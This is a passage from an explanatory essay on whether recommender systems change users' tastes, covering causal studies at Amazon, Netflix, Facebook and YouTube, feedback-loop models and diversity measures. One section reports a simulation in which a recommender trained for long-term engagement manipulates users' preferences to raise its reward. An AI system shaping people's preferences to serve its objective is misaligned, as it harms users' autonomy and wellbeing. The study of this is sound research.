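When users choose for themselves, a left item is followed by another with probability 2/3 in both populations. In A, this happens because people who choose left tend to like left-leaning items. Randomly assigning the first item breaks its link with the user's taste, so any remaining effect must come from the item itself. With 300 users in each group, we should expect about 150 left choices in each if the population is A. If it is B, we should expect about 200 in the group shown a left item first and 100 in the other.

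The test assumes that assigned exposure acts like a choice. If a ball goes into the urn only when people choose an item themselves, an assigned item will do nothing, and B will look exactly like A. People might also resent an item they didn't ask for and turn against it, which would make the effect of their own choices look smaller than it is, or even reversed.

A feed can also show Ruth a video that she doesn't watch. Suppose everyone belongs to population B, a random half of them swipe past the assigned item, and only watching adds a ball to a user's urn. The chance of a left choice after an assigned left item is then 7/12. It would also be 7/12 if everyone watched but only half the users had growing urns and the other half had fixed tastes. Dropping the people who swiped past could bias the result, because in A the people who agree to watch a left-leaning item are disproportionately those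 who already lean left.

On a real platform, the reinforcement that the urn models may happen in the software rather than in the person. When Ruth watches an assigned political video, the app records it and may offer her more politics. Her next choice is then more likely to be political even if her tastes haven't changed. This is still state dependence under Heckman's definition, which covers changed options as well as changed preferences. To find out whether her tastes have changed, the researcher has to give both groups the same items to choose from at the second step.

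Heckman tried to divide the effect of work experience in a similar way. He estimated that about 49% of its effect on later employment came through higher wages, and the rest through channels that could include a greater liking for work. He called the estimate tentative, and it depended on an assumption about local unemployment that he admitted others could easily challenge.

### Clicks that would have happened anyway

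Whether recommendations cause the clicks they receive is a simpler question than whether they change tastes. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015) studied the simpler question for Amazon in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*. They used browsing records from September 2013 to May 2014, covering 2.1 million users of a Microsoft browser toolbar and 23.4 million visits to product pages. About 30% of those visits came from clicks on recommendations.

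That figure overstates the effect of the recommendations. In an example from Sharma and colleagues, a shopper looking at winter gloves sees a recommended hat and clicks on it. The shopper may have been about to search for a hat anyway, in which case the recommendation only saved a search. They call this a convenience click, as opposed to a causal click, which would not have happened without the recommendation.

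To separate the two, they looked for products whose traffic suddenly jumped to at least five times its usual level while direct visits to the products recommended beside them stayed nearly flat. They needed the second condition because publicity can raise interest in both. When the writer George Saunders promoted a new book on a television show, for example, viewers may have gone looking for his older books too. If interest in the recommended product hasn't changed, the extra clicks on it must come from people who saw the recommendation.

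Suppose a book normally gets 100 visits a day, and 12 of them lead to a click on a recommended book. One day it gets 1,000 extra visits, which produce 30 extra clicks. The recommendation therefore causes about 3% of visitors to click, which on a normal day is only 3 of the 12 clicks. These numbers are invented, but the proportions are close to what Sharma and colleagues found. Using more than 4,000 such surges, they estimated a causal click rate of about 3% and concluded that at least 75% of recommendation clicks would probably have happened anyway.

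The estimate applies to people who arrive during a surge, who may be less inclined to browse than regular shoppers. If so, recommendations cause a larger share of ordinary clicks than the estimate implies. However, a 2012 experiment on a Latin American shopping site gives the estimate some support. The site randomly showed or withheld recommendations for 600,000 users, and the recommendations increased page views by only 5–9%. Both results concern shopping on older systems, so they are weak evidence about a modern feed where nearly everything on screen is a recommendation.

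### The same problem with two million Netflix users

Netflix has far better data, including what it showed each user and where on the page. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of people's viewing the recommendations cause, using the viewing records of about 2 million American users between 18 February and 25 March 2025. Five of the six authors worked at Netflix and the other was a paid contractor.

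Their model treats each day as a choice between roughly 7,000 titles and watching nothing. It gives title $j$ a value for user $i$ on day $t$:

$$u_{ijt} = A_{it}\cdot B_j + \sum_r \beta_{jr}R_{ijrt} + \varepsilon_{ijt}$$

The first term is a match score, like the one for Ruth's videos, between the user's current preferences, $A_{it}$, and the title, $B_j$. $R_{ijrt}$ equals 1 if Netflix recommends the title to the user in position $r$ on the page and 0 otherwise, and $\beta_{jr}$ is the bonus the title gets from appearing there. The last term is random. The user watches the title with the highest value, or nothing if no title's value exceeds that of not watching.

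Netflix recommends titles to people who are likely to want them, so a large bonus from being recommended and a good match look much the same in the data. Netflix also shows people some titles partly at random, to learn how they respond. Zielnicki and colleagues control for the information the recommender had about each user and title, and treat the remaining variation in what people saw as if it were random.

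Netflix tested the model in a five-week experiment. It randomly placed users in eight groups of about a million each and showed each group more of one kind of title, such as films rather than series, and less of everything else. When a title loses viewers because fewer people see it on the page, some of them switch to other titles and some watch nothing. The model's predictions of where viewers would go had a correlation of 0.86 with what happened, out of a maximum of 1. This is good evidence that the model captures how people respond, over a few weeks, to changes in what Netflix displays.

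With the model, they could ask why people watch recommended titles so much more than other people watch the same titles without a recommendation. Let $\bar{Y}(1)$ be the average user's chance of watching a title if Netflix recommends it and $\bar{Y}(0)$ the chance if it doesn't. Let $\bar{Y}^T(1)$ and $\bar{Y}^T(0)$ be the same chances for the users Netflix actually picks to receive the recommendation. The gap then has three parts:

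$$\bar{Y}^T(1)-\bar{Y}(0) = \underbrace{\bar{Y}^T(0)-\bar{Y}(0)}_{\text{selection}} + \underbrace{\bar{Y}(1)-\bar{Y}(0)}_{\text{exposure}} + \underbrace{\left[\bar{Y}^T(1)-\bar{Y}^T(0)\right]-\left[\bar{Y}(1)-\bar{Y}(0)\right]}_{\text{targeting}}$$

Selection accounts for 51.3% of the gap, targeting for 41.9% and exposure for 6.8%. Suppose the people Netflix picks watch a title 100 more times than an equally large group of average users who don't get the recommendation. About 51 of those extra viewings would have happened without the recommendation, because Netflix picked people who already wanted the title. Another 7 are what the recommendation would have added among average users. The other 42 are the additional effect of recommending the title to people who were easier to persuade.

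Targeting counts as an effect of recommendations rather than of existing taste, because the viewings it produces depend on the user's taste but would not have happened without the recommendation. Targeting and exposure together make up 48.7% of the gap, so recommendations cause nearly half of it. That figure is a share of a gap between groups, so it can't be compared directly with the 25% for Amazon, which is the share of all recommendation clicks that the recommendations caused.

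The size of the targeting share also depends on the model giving a title in a given position the same bonus for every user. The people Netflix picks can therefore respond more strongly only because of their existing preferences and the other titles on offer. The model can't represent some users trusting Netflix's suggestions more than others do.

The split also doesn't show whether recommendations change what people like. The model estimates a user's preferences, $A_{it}$, from everything the user has watched, including titles watched because Netflix recommended them. The comparison therefore removes today's recommendation but not the effect of earlier ones on those preferences. Suppose Ruth had no interest in baking contests until Netflix suggested one in February, and by March she is looking for more. The model updates her preferences, and her extra interest in the next baking contest counts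 towards selection, as if she had liked them before Netflix suggested one.

Selection could therefore be 51.3% whether tastes were fixed or Netflix had created many of them. Zielnicki and colleagues say their random variation can also help identify state dependence, but they aimed to model how preferences evolve and did not try to separate state dependence from fixed taste.

### Experiments hidden in ordinary use

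Random variation like Netflix's is common. Platforms test new versions, try out items to learn how people respond, and often pick at random from a set of good candidates instead of always showing the top one. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) proposes treating each of these random picks as a "micro experiment" on a single person.

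Suppose Ruth's app is equally likely to show her an election debate or a cooking lesson, and it happens to show the debate. Nobody else might ever face the same pair, but researchers can collect millions of moments when the app could have shown either a political video or a non-political one, and compare what people did next. Political enthusiasts will more often face two political candidates, and researchers exclude those moments because they offer no contrast. When the pair is mixed, chance decides which video the person gets, so the comparison is fair even if the researchers know nothing about anyone's tastes.

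For this to work, the platform must log not only what it showed and how the user responded, but also at least one item it could have shown instead and how likely that item was to be shown relative to the one it chose. If the debate was three times as likely to be shown as the lesson, researchers can use that ratio to correct for the difference. According to Athey and colleagues, systems that narrow their candidates in stages often log the ones they reject, but not all systems log the relative chances. An outsider with a browser extension can't recover the rejected items or their relative chances.

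If the outcome is the user's next choice, a micro experiment is the same test that separated populations A and B, except that the platform has already run it. It is also less artificial than assigning an item, because the person sees the video in an ordinary feed.

The resulting estimate gives the effect of political videos as this particular algorithm serves them, including the effect of whatever tends to come with them. If the app's political videos are also angrier than its other videos, the estimate will include the effect of anger. Athey and colleagues argue that a platform needs to know this combined effect before it decides to show more political videos. Someone who wants to know whether a viewpoint persuades people needs to separate its effect from that of the tone.

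The method also provides the least evidence about the users of greatest concern. If someone's feed has narrowed until every candidate video takes the same political side, it produces no mixed pairs, so the method can't show how the other side's videos would affect that person. Each micro experiment changes only one item, so comparing single picks would not reveal whether an effect on the next choice disappears by the following morning, or whether an effect too small to detect builds up over a thousand videos.

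## How a feedback loop could run away

One political video might make Ruth slightly more likely to choose another. That small effect could keep building up over a thousand videos, or level off after the first twenty. The outcome depends on how quickly her interest fades on its own and how much the recommender adds to it with each video.

### Amplified taste and runaway interest

Suppose $x_t$ is Ruth's interest in politics at step $t$, and that it follows an invented rule:

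$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + b\,x_t + u$$

The number $a$ is the share of Ruth's interest that carries over from one step to the next. The recommender adds $b\,x_t$ because it shows her more politics when she seems more interested. Her steady underlying taste adds $u$ at each step, whatever the app does. The number $b$ is the product of two of the effects that Stray and colleagues want researchers to measure. If an extra unit of interest brings Ruth half a unit more political content, and each unit of content raises her interest by 0.1, then $b$ is 0.05.

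Let $a$ be 0.9, so that Ruth loses a tenth of her interest at each step. Without a recommender, her interest settles at $10u$, where the loss cancels what her taste adds. With $b = 0.05$, she loses only a twentieth at each step, and her interest settles at $20u$. If an exciting debate then raises her interest by 1, 0.60 of that increase is left after ten steps, and it continues to fade. With $b = 0.15$, the increase grows to 1.63 after ten steps and keeps growing.

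| $b$ | $a + b$ | What remains of a shock of 1 after ten steps | Where interest settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no recommender) | 0.90 | 0.35 | $10u$ |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.60 | $20u$ |
| 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.90 | $100u$ |
| 0.15 | 1.05 | 1.63 | It never settles |

A shock grows only if $a + b$ is more than 1. Just below 1, the loop is stable but still multiplies Ruth's interest by ten, so a large effect of recommendations is not evidence of a runaway loop.

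In a stable loop, people's tastes determine where they end up. Two users with the same $u$ reach the same level wherever they started. Users whose tastes are 1 and 1.2 settle at 20 and 24 instead of 10 and 12, so the loop exaggerates a real difference between them. In the runaway loop, a gap of 0.1 between two users with identical tastes grows to 13 after a hundred steps.

Neither loop causes lock-in under this rule. If the app stops recommending, $b$ becomes 0 and interest falls back towards $10u$, however high it had climbed.

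### Opinions on a scale with two ends

Nobody can be more than entirely in favour of something, so models of opinion usually have a maximum and a minimum. De Pasquale and colleagues describe a simple one. A user's opinion $x$ lies between 0 and 1, and each recommended item, with stance $r$, pulls it part of the way towards itself:

$$x_{t+1} = (1-w)\,x_t + w\,r_t$$

The recommender shows items with a stance of 1 to everyone above 0.5 and items with a stance of 0 to everyone else. If $w$ is 0.1, two people who start at 0.51 and 0.49 are at 0.83 and 0.17 after ten steps. They move apart because the recommender shows them content more extreme than their own opinions. If it showed each person items that matched their opinion exactly, neither would move.

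Nothing in that rule holds people to the views they started with. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, add such an anchor. Their scale runs from −1 to 1, and every article $p$ is either −1 or 1:

$$o_{t+1} = \alpha\,o_0 + \beta\,o_t + \gamma\,p_t$$

The three weights add up to 1, and $o_0$ is the user's initial opinion. The user clicks on an article with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,o\,p$, so agreement makes a click more likely. The recommender usually shows whichever side has received more clicks per showing, and occasionally shows the other.

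Suppose a user starts at 0.2 and gives equal weight to the starting opinion and to new articles. The formula puts the user's long-run average opinion at 0.1 if the articles are an even mix. If they are all positive, opinion rises to 0.6 and stops, because the starting opinion keeps pulling it back. At 0.6 the user clicks on 80% of positive articles, up from 60% at the start. The recommender therefore gains clicks from the change in opinion, even though it only counts past clicks and cannot plan such a change. If it shows a negative article one time in ten, opinion settles at 0.5 and the recommender loses some of those clicks.

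The same user could also end up on the other side. If negative articles happen to do better in the first few showings, the recommender may switch to those, and seeing them repeatedly moves the user to −0.4. The user then clicks on 70% of negative articles and 30% of positive ones, which makes the recommender's choice look right. This loop has a limit, but chance can still decide which side of an issue someone ends up on.

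All this depends on the assumption that a headline shifts a user's opinion even if they don't click on it, and equally whether or not they agree with it. Rossi and colleagues made this assumption to isolate the recommender's effect, since under it a balanced set of headlines would not bias a user.

### Interests that drift without limit

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, five DeepMind researchers give a formal definition of an interest that runs to an extreme. They write $\mu_t$ for a user's interests in all items at time $t$, and measure how far those interests have moved from where they started. Interests are weakly degenerate if

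$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}\lVert \mu_t-\mu_0\rVert = \infty$$

which means that the distance eventually exceeds any limit, though it may shrink again afterwards. They are strongly degenerate if the distance goes to infinity and stays there. Infinite interest sounds absurd, but in the paper's simulations it only means that the chance of a click approaches 0% or 100%.

Weak degeneracy occurs if interest above some threshold always has a chance of rising and interest below it always has a chance of falling. This condition is mild enough to hold without a feedback loop. Someone whose interest went up or down by one each day on a coin toss would meet it. Ruth would also meet it in the stable loop with $b = 0.05$ if random shocks to her interest followed a bell curve, because a bell curve eventually produces a shock of any size.

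The condition for strong degeneracy is closer to a runaway loop. Very high interest must rise further on average, very low interest must fall further, and no single step can exceed a fixed size. In the simplest version, $\mu_{t+1} = (1+k)\mu_t + b$, interest runs away if $k$ is above 0. The factor $1+k$ plays the same role as $a+b$ in Ruth's case.

The researchers then simulated a user who saw five of 100 items at a time for 5,000 rounds. For about half the items, a click slightly raised the user's interest and a pass lowered it, while the rest had the opposite effect. Whenever the recommender chose items by their expected appeal, both the items on display and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to the five most self-reinforcing items. Choosing items at random also caused drift, but far more slowly. In this model, the instability comes from how the user responds, and the recommender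 only changes how fast the user's interests drift.

Exploration, which means showing some items partly at random to learn how people respond, had mixed effects. Adding a little random noise to a recommender that knew the user's interests perfectly sped up the drift, because it turned up items that were even more self-reinforcing than those already shown. Adding more noise slowed the drift.

Adding new items helped more reliably. If the catalogue never grows, a recommender that runs forever must show at least one item an unlimited number of times. When the catalogue grew from 100 items to about 600 over 10,000 rounds, drift stopped under random selection and almost stopped under a method that tries every new item. A method with weaker exploration needed about 50,000 items. The recommenders with perfect information about the user's interests or responses still produced runaway interests at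 that rate.

YouTube has plenty of new videos, but this remedy depends on treating every item as unrelated to the rest. If a new cooking lesson increases Ruth's interest in cooking generally, it doesn't count as a new item here. The remedy needs new subjects, which appear much more slowly than new videos.

### Preference amplification in matrix factorisation

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, object to the same assumption, because recommenders use a user's response to one item to predict their response to similar ones. They analyse matrix factorisation, the technique behind the lists of numbers for Ruth and her videos. The method starts with a table that has a row for every user and a column for every item, and is mostly blank because each user has tried only a few of the items. It chooses the lists so that the scores they produce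 are close to the known entries, then fills in the blanks with those scores.

In their model, the system turns an item's score $s$ into a predicted chance $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ that the user will like it. The true chance is

$$\pi = \sigma(s) + \gamma\,\alpha(s)\,r(s), \qquad r(s) \approx 2.33\,s\,e^{-s^2}$$

Here $\gamma$ is how easily the user is influenced, from 0 to 1, and $\alpha(s)$ keeps the result between 0 and 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.5 and the score is 0.5, the system predicts a 62% chance that the user will like the item, but the true chance is 79%. The system raises the score in response, and the true chance then exceeds the new prediction too. If an item's score is negative, the user is less likely to like it than the system predicts, so the score keeps falling.

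Kalimeris and colleagues prove that this process has only one resting point, where every score is zero and the user has no preferences. From any other start, the numbers in the user's list grow in overall size at every step if the items are varied enough. In simulations, items split into those the user was almost certain to like and those they were almost certain to reject. When users leaned towards a rare type of content, it took up more and more of their recommendations, even if it made up only 0.1% of the catalogue. The recommendations reached it through ordinary items that resembled it.

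The proof relies heavily on its formula for the user, which defines true liking as the system's prediction plus a push in the same direction, so the prediction can be right only when the score is zero. Taken literally, this means the user has no tastes apart from the system's estimate of them, and deleting Ruth's data would make her indifferent to cooking. The push also shrinks as opinions get stronger, adding only about half a percentage point at a score of 2. Kalimeris and colleagues leave open how fast preferences would drift.

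They also report an experiment at Facebook, where three of the four worked. It involved people whose recommended videos over a week were, on average, more than 25% borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allowed. For about 37,000 of these users, Facebook multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1 for three weeks, while a control group of the same size kept the usual ranking. The first group saw progressively less of this content, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%.

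This experiment tested a remedy, not the loop itself, because it did not measure whether the control group's taste for the videos was growing. The rise in engagement counts slightly against strong preference amplification, since people who had come to love these videos should have become less active when they got fewer of them. But engagement may have risen only because people are more willing to like or comment on other kinds of video when their friends can see them do it.

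### Measuring the shift before release

Before releasing a new recommender, a company might want to know how it would change users' preferences. Carroll and colleagues propose training a model on past users' choices to predict how their preferences would develop under the new recommender. Preferences also change on their own, so the prediction needs a baseline. They use the change that would occur if the recommender picked items at random, which they call "natural".

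They then compare the two sets of preferences on the same items. If $x_t$ is the item a user chooses, $u_t$ the preferences the user has under the recommender and $u_t^{0}$ the preferences the same user would have had under the baseline, the distance is

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^{\top}u_t - x_t^{\top}u_t^{0}\right]$$

$D$ is how much more people enjoy what they now watch than they would have if their preferences had changed naturally. A large $D$ is a reason to investigate, but it can't show that a change is bad, because people also develop new tastes they are glad to have.

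Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users whose choices were easier to predict if they held certain preferences. They compared a recommender trained only for immediate engagement with one trained by reinforcement learning for longer-term engagement. They also trained a long-term recommender with a penalty for moving users away from their starting or natural preferences. The table shows the average value to each user of the items they chose, judged by three sets of preferences.

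| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Starting preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender earned the most engagement, but with items that people would have disliked overall if their preferences had developed naturally. This is the behaviour Russell warned about. The recommender trained for immediate engagement also shifted people's preferences, though less, so removing the long-term incentive would not remove the effect. The penalty reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this reduction slight, but it is about 30%, which a company might well refuse to accept.

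The simulation was designed so that a recommender could gain by changing its users. Following an economic theory in which people partly choose their preferences for convenience, the simulated users came to like what they expected the app to offer. The result therefore shows what a long-term incentive can lead to when people are this easy to influence.

Using the method on a real platform would be harder. A random selection of videos is a poor stand-in for life without a recommender, because those videos would also influence people. As with the Netflix model, the trained model's estimates could also treat the effect of earlier recommendations as a lasting taste. Even in the simulation, the model could greatly overestimate a recommender's score. When Carroll and colleagues trained an unpenalised long-term recommender on predicted users, the model estimated its total across the three measures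 at 7.17, but the true total was 3.36. The model still ranked it well below the recommender with the penalty.

It is also unclear how many platforms train recommenders this way. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues pointed to successful work by YouTube and Meta, among others. In 2026, De Pasquale and colleagues wrote that such methods were still largely experimental and not yet widely used.

### What could stop the loop

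Each of these models depends on an assumption about how people respond to recommendations, and a different assumption can produce a loop that settles. The models therefore can't show how often runaway loops happen.

People get bored, for example. Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2023), in *Ex2Vec*, studied how users of the music service Deezer listened between August and December 2022 to songs released that August. On the first play, people heard most of the song about 62% of the time. This share rose at first and later fell for songs they went on to play at least 17 times, but fell from the start for songs they played 5 to 16 times. *Discovery Dynamics* (2022) cites a review of 81 articles on repeated exposure that found the same rise and fall in how much people like something.

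Adding boredom to Ruth's loop can keep it from running away. Suppose $b$ starts at 0.15, the runaway value, but falls by 0.01 for each unit of interest, and $u$ is 0.5. Her interest grows at first and then settles at 10, the same level it would reach if $b$ were fixed at 0.05. A researcher who saw only the early growth could easily mistake this for a runaway loop.

The Deezer data are limited evidence about beliefs. Sguerra and colleagues grouped songs by how often each person eventually played them, so the early rise may partly reflect which songs people were going to love anyway. Someone who is tired of a song may also still want more of the same genre, which a recommender can supply indefinitely. Sguerra and colleagues make the broader point that people can like both the Beatles and the Rolling Stones. Similarly, an interest in politics need not replace an interest in cooking, although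 moving towards one side of a left-right scale does mean moving away from the other.

Other sources of information can also stop a loop. If half of what Ruth sees about politics comes from television, friends and other sources that take no account of her clicks, the recommender has about half as much influence. A $b$ of 0.15 becomes 0.075, and the total drops below 1. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) simulates a whole population and allows for this by having people follow recommendations only some of the time. Exploration by the app has a similar effect because it makes part of the feed independent of Ruth's interest. Friends are less reliable at stopping a loop. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that people who mainly talk to like-minded friends can drift further from other groups even if their feeds are varied.

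### Discovering a taste or acquiring one

Ruth may start watching political videos after the app recommends one because she has found out that she likes them. Her taste hasn't changed, but she knows more about it. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?*, model this as a statistical problem. Each person has fixed preferences $\beta$ but doesn't know them, and tries to work them out from how much they enjoy each experience:

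$$\text{enjoyment} = \text{baseline} + x^{\top}\beta + \text{noise}$$

Here $x$ lists what the experience contained. A recommender can slow this learning without changing anyone's preferences, because people learn little about how much they enjoy each feature when the features always appear together. Suppose Ruth gets 3 units of enjoyment from cooking and 1 from politics, but her app only shows her reports on food prices, which involve both. Each report gives her 4 units, and she can't tell how much comes from each part. She could watch a hundred of them and still think that most of her enjoyment comes from politics. One cooking lesson with no politics in it would help her more than another hundred reports.

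Della Lena and colleagues prove that, if the provider doesn't know the user's preferences, it can slow the user's learning most by continuing to offer the combinations that already dominate what the user has consumed, and speed it up most by breaking those combinations apart. A narrow feed could therefore keep Ruth from finding out what she likes, while a more varied one could permanently change what she chooses.

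This makes experiments harder to interpret. If researchers show randomly chosen users a political video and those users then choose more politics, the video may have created a taste or revealed one. A newly discovered taste would also last after the recommender was gone, so it could look like lock-in. But discovery should end. Once people with the same underlying tastes have tried enough different things, they should make similar choices, even if they began with different feeds. In a runaway loop they would keep moving apart. The paper is theoretical, so it doesn't establish how much of the change in real users' choices comes from discovery.

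### Division without personalised ranking

Users of a platform can also divide into camps without a recommender that learns each user's tastes. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, built a social network of 500 users, each simulated by a language model. They based the users' ages, incomes, politics and interests on people in a US election survey. At each of 10,000 steps, a random user could write a post about the news, repost something or follow someone. Users saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts they followed and five from other accounts. Posts that many others had shared were more likely to appear. The posts from other accounts were not personalized.

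The users still split along party lines. Larooij and Törnberg measured this with an index that is 0 if people follow both sides equally and −1 if they follow only their own. It averaged −0.84 over five runs, meaning about 92% of follows stayed within a party. They attribute the split to a different loop, in which users find new accounts to follow through reposts from accounts they already follow.

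The platform did have some algorithmic ranking, since half of each feed favoured popular posts. But when Larooij and Törnberg showed those posts in chronological order instead, the party split did not shrink. Showing users more posts from the other party also made little difference. The most effective change, favouring posts that scored well for empathy and reasoning, only moved the index to −0.74.

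If real people behave like this, a divided network is not evidence that personalised ranking divided it. However, the simulation measured whom users followed, not whether their opinions changed. Its result is closer to preference sorting, in which people who already have a party choose to follow others like themselves.

It also depends on language models choosing accounts as people would. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) warn in their review of such simulations, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, that the models often exaggerate stereotypes of the groups they imitate. A model trained on many texts about American politics may simulate a Republican who follows only Republicans because that is how people write about Republicans. The models may also reproduce patterns from their training data instead of generating them afresh. Even an accurate simulation would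 show only one way a division could arise, since other causes could produce the same division.

Researchers have begun to compare simulated users with real people. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, gave 13,835 simulated users feeds of real posts from X and added news to some of them. The extra news increased engagement with news, as it had in an earlier experiment on people, and the increase relative to the amount added was similar in both. Moving two news posts to the top of the feed had the largest effect, raising news from 1.1% to 40.8% of everything the simulated users engaged with. Li and colleagues did not check that figure against human behaviour.

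## What recommenders add to what users would choose

Simulated users can show how a feed might narrow. To find out what a real recommender adds, researchers have to measure how varied its feed is and compare that with what the same people would have watched without it. Variety is fairly easy to measure, but studies differ in how they make the comparison.

### Why a diversity score needs a baseline

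The usual measure of variety is Shannon entropy. Researchers sort the items in a feed into categories, work out the share $p_k$ that falls into each one, and calculate

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

The result is in bits. It is 0 if every item falls into one category and highest if the items are spread evenly across the categories, because the next item's category is then hardest to guess. With two categories, the maximum is 1 bit.

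Suppose Ruth's brother Dan has a feed in which 90% of the political videos are conservative and 10% are liberal. The entropy is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.47 bits, less than half the score of an even split. If Dan picked every video himself, 95% would be conservative and 5% liberal, which scores only 0.29 bits. The app has widened his exposure by doubling the share of liberal videos he sees, even though his feed looks like a filter bubble.

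Comparing Dan's feed with last month's shows whether it is changing, and comparing it with everything on the platform shows how far it differs from the supply, but neither baseline shows what he would have chosen. If 90% of all new political videos were conservative, his feed would match the supply exactly, even if he would have chosen a different mix.

Entropy also doesn't measure which category dominates. If Dan's feed flipped to 90% liberal, it would still score 0.47 bits. And the score depends on how finely researchers divide the content. A feed of half cooking lessons and half kitchen tours scores 1 bit if those are separate categories and 0 if both count as cooking.

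### Three phenomena called a filter bubble

Studies also differ in what they expect to be narrow. Albert, Leysen and colleagues, in *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?* (2026), analysed 40 empirical studies published from 2011 to 2024 and found that they used the term for three different phenomena:

- an algorithmic exposure bubble, in which the system shows a narrow range of items
- a user-behaviour-narrowing bubble, in which people click on or watch a narrow range
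- a preference-reinforcement bubble, in which people's existing tastes or opinions harden or gradually shift

These correspond closely to the three variables that Stray and colleagues want researchers to measure together, and they can easily move in different directions. If the app raises the liberal share of Dan's feed from 10% to 30% and he skips every one of the extra videos, his exposure has widened but his viewing hasn't. If the extra videos annoy him, his opinions may even harden. Three studies of Dan, each measuring a different variable, could therefore correctly report that his filter bubble had shrunk, stayed the same and grown.

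The review can't show how common each usage is, because Albert and colleagues didn't choose papers for that purpose. They found 116 relevant papers and read them in batches of ten, choosing later batches to fill gaps, until new papers stopped adding ideas. They also left out studies that looked only at the consequences of bubbles. They point out that the three kinds of study share a limitation, since most vary the algorithm and few vary the interface or the supply of items.

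### Whether a user can get out

A narrow feed is more worrying if its user is trying to leave it. Feng, Xu and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles*, which they presented at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2026, turn this idea into a measure called Bubble Escape Potential. They run the same simulated users through the same recommender twice. In one run the users actively look for things outside their tastes, and in the other they rely on the recommendations. If $D_{u,t}$ is the number of different categories the system shows user $u$ in round $t$ of the exploring run, and $D'_{u,t}$ the number in the relying run, then

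$$\text{BEP} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\sum_u D_{u,t}}{\sum_u D'_{u,t}}$$

A score of 1.24 means that exploring gets users 24% more categories. Feng and colleagues read a lower score as a more severe bubble.

One study tested six recommenders on film and book data over eight rounds, using 200 users simulated by a language model. The more accurate recommenders tended to have lower scores. On films, TiCoSeRec, an accurate system, scored 1.24, while random selection scored 1.35. Replacing some recommendations with random ones at first worsened the score, which fell until about 30% of the list was random and returned to its original level only at about 70%.

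The measure improves on entropy alone because it takes the user's behaviour into account, but it would give the same score, 1, to a system that showed everyone every category and to one that never showed anyone more than one. The score for random selection is also suspicious. A random recommender ignores what users do, so exploring shouldn't help, and the score should be about 1 if both runs produced lists of the same length. Feng and colleagues also made the exploring users more active, so these users probably looked through more pages and saw more categories as a result. If so, part of every score reflects how much people browse rather than how the system responds to them.

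### Four bots with one history

The YouTube experiment by Hosseinmardi and colleagues uses a baseline much closer to the one needed for Dan's case. They gave each video the political score of its channel, with 0 as the centre, positive scores to the right, and a standard deviation of 0.08. They chose 125 viewing histories, 32 from people who watched mostly centrist news and 93 from people who watched far-right channels. Far-right histories made up about 1% of the full sample, so an ordinary survey would have included very few.

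For each history, four bots logged in to YouTube and watched the person's first 60 videos in order. This was the learning phase. Because all four had watched the same things, YouTube had no reason to treat them differently. In the observation phase, each bot watched 60 more videos:

- The control bot kept following the person's actual history.
- The "up next" bot always took the top video in the sidebar, the list beside the video that is playing.
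- A third bot picked at random from the top 30 sidebar videos.
- A fourth picked at random from the top 15 videos on the homepage.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues then subtracted the score of what a recommendation-following bot watched from the score of what the person watched:

$$\hat{y}^{\text{pref}} = y^{\text{expr}} - y^{\text{alg}}$$

If the next 60 videos Dan chooses have an average partisanship score of 0.20 and the up-next bot's videos average 0.12, the researchers attribute the difference of 0.08 to his preferences. If the bot's average were higher than Dan's, YouTube would be recommending more partisan videos than he chose.

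The difference was small for people with centrist histories and grew with the amount of far-right content a person had watched. In a regression that accounted for each person's history, the baseline difference was 0.047 for the homepage bot, 0.029 for the up-next bot and 0.016 for the random sidebar bot, so the homepage had the strongest moderating effect. The pattern was similar for people with far-left histories and for bots that also subscribed to the person's favourite channels.

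The difference did not change much over the 60 videos. A bot that follows recommendations is a complete feedback loop with no person in it. These bots did not drift towards the extremes, as they should have if YouTube's software amplified partisanship by itself.

Earlier research found that people who watch several far-right videos in quick succession go on to watch more of them, which could mean that YouTube's recommender gives too much weight to a short burst of viewing. Hosseinmardi and colleagues tested this with people who had such a burst at the end of the learning phase. These people generally went on to watch more partisan videos than the bots with the same history, so the burst seems to reflect a change in what they wanted.

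The subtraction compares a person who used YouTube with a bot that followed its recommendations, but neither shows what the person would have watched without recommendations. Dan's history from 2021 and 2022 includes videos that YouTube recommended to him at the time. He also doesn't choose at random. If 3 of the 30 videos in his sidebar are far-right, a bot that picks at random will usually miss them, while Dan may click on all three. The sidebar is then more moderate on average than Dan, yet it supplied every far-right video he watched. So the experiment is good evidence that YouTube did not push passive viewers towards the extremes, but much weaker evidence that it did nothing to help partisans find more of what they wanted.

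Bots with 44 far-right viewing histories watched moderate videos to test how quickly YouTube's recommendations would stop reflecting those histories. The sidebar took about 30 videos, while a small share of far-right videos remained on the homepage even after 90. The bots packed several months of viewing into two or three days, so these counts can't be converted into days. The results apply to desktop viewing in early 2023, after YouTube's 2019 changes.

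### Nudging YouTube towards the news

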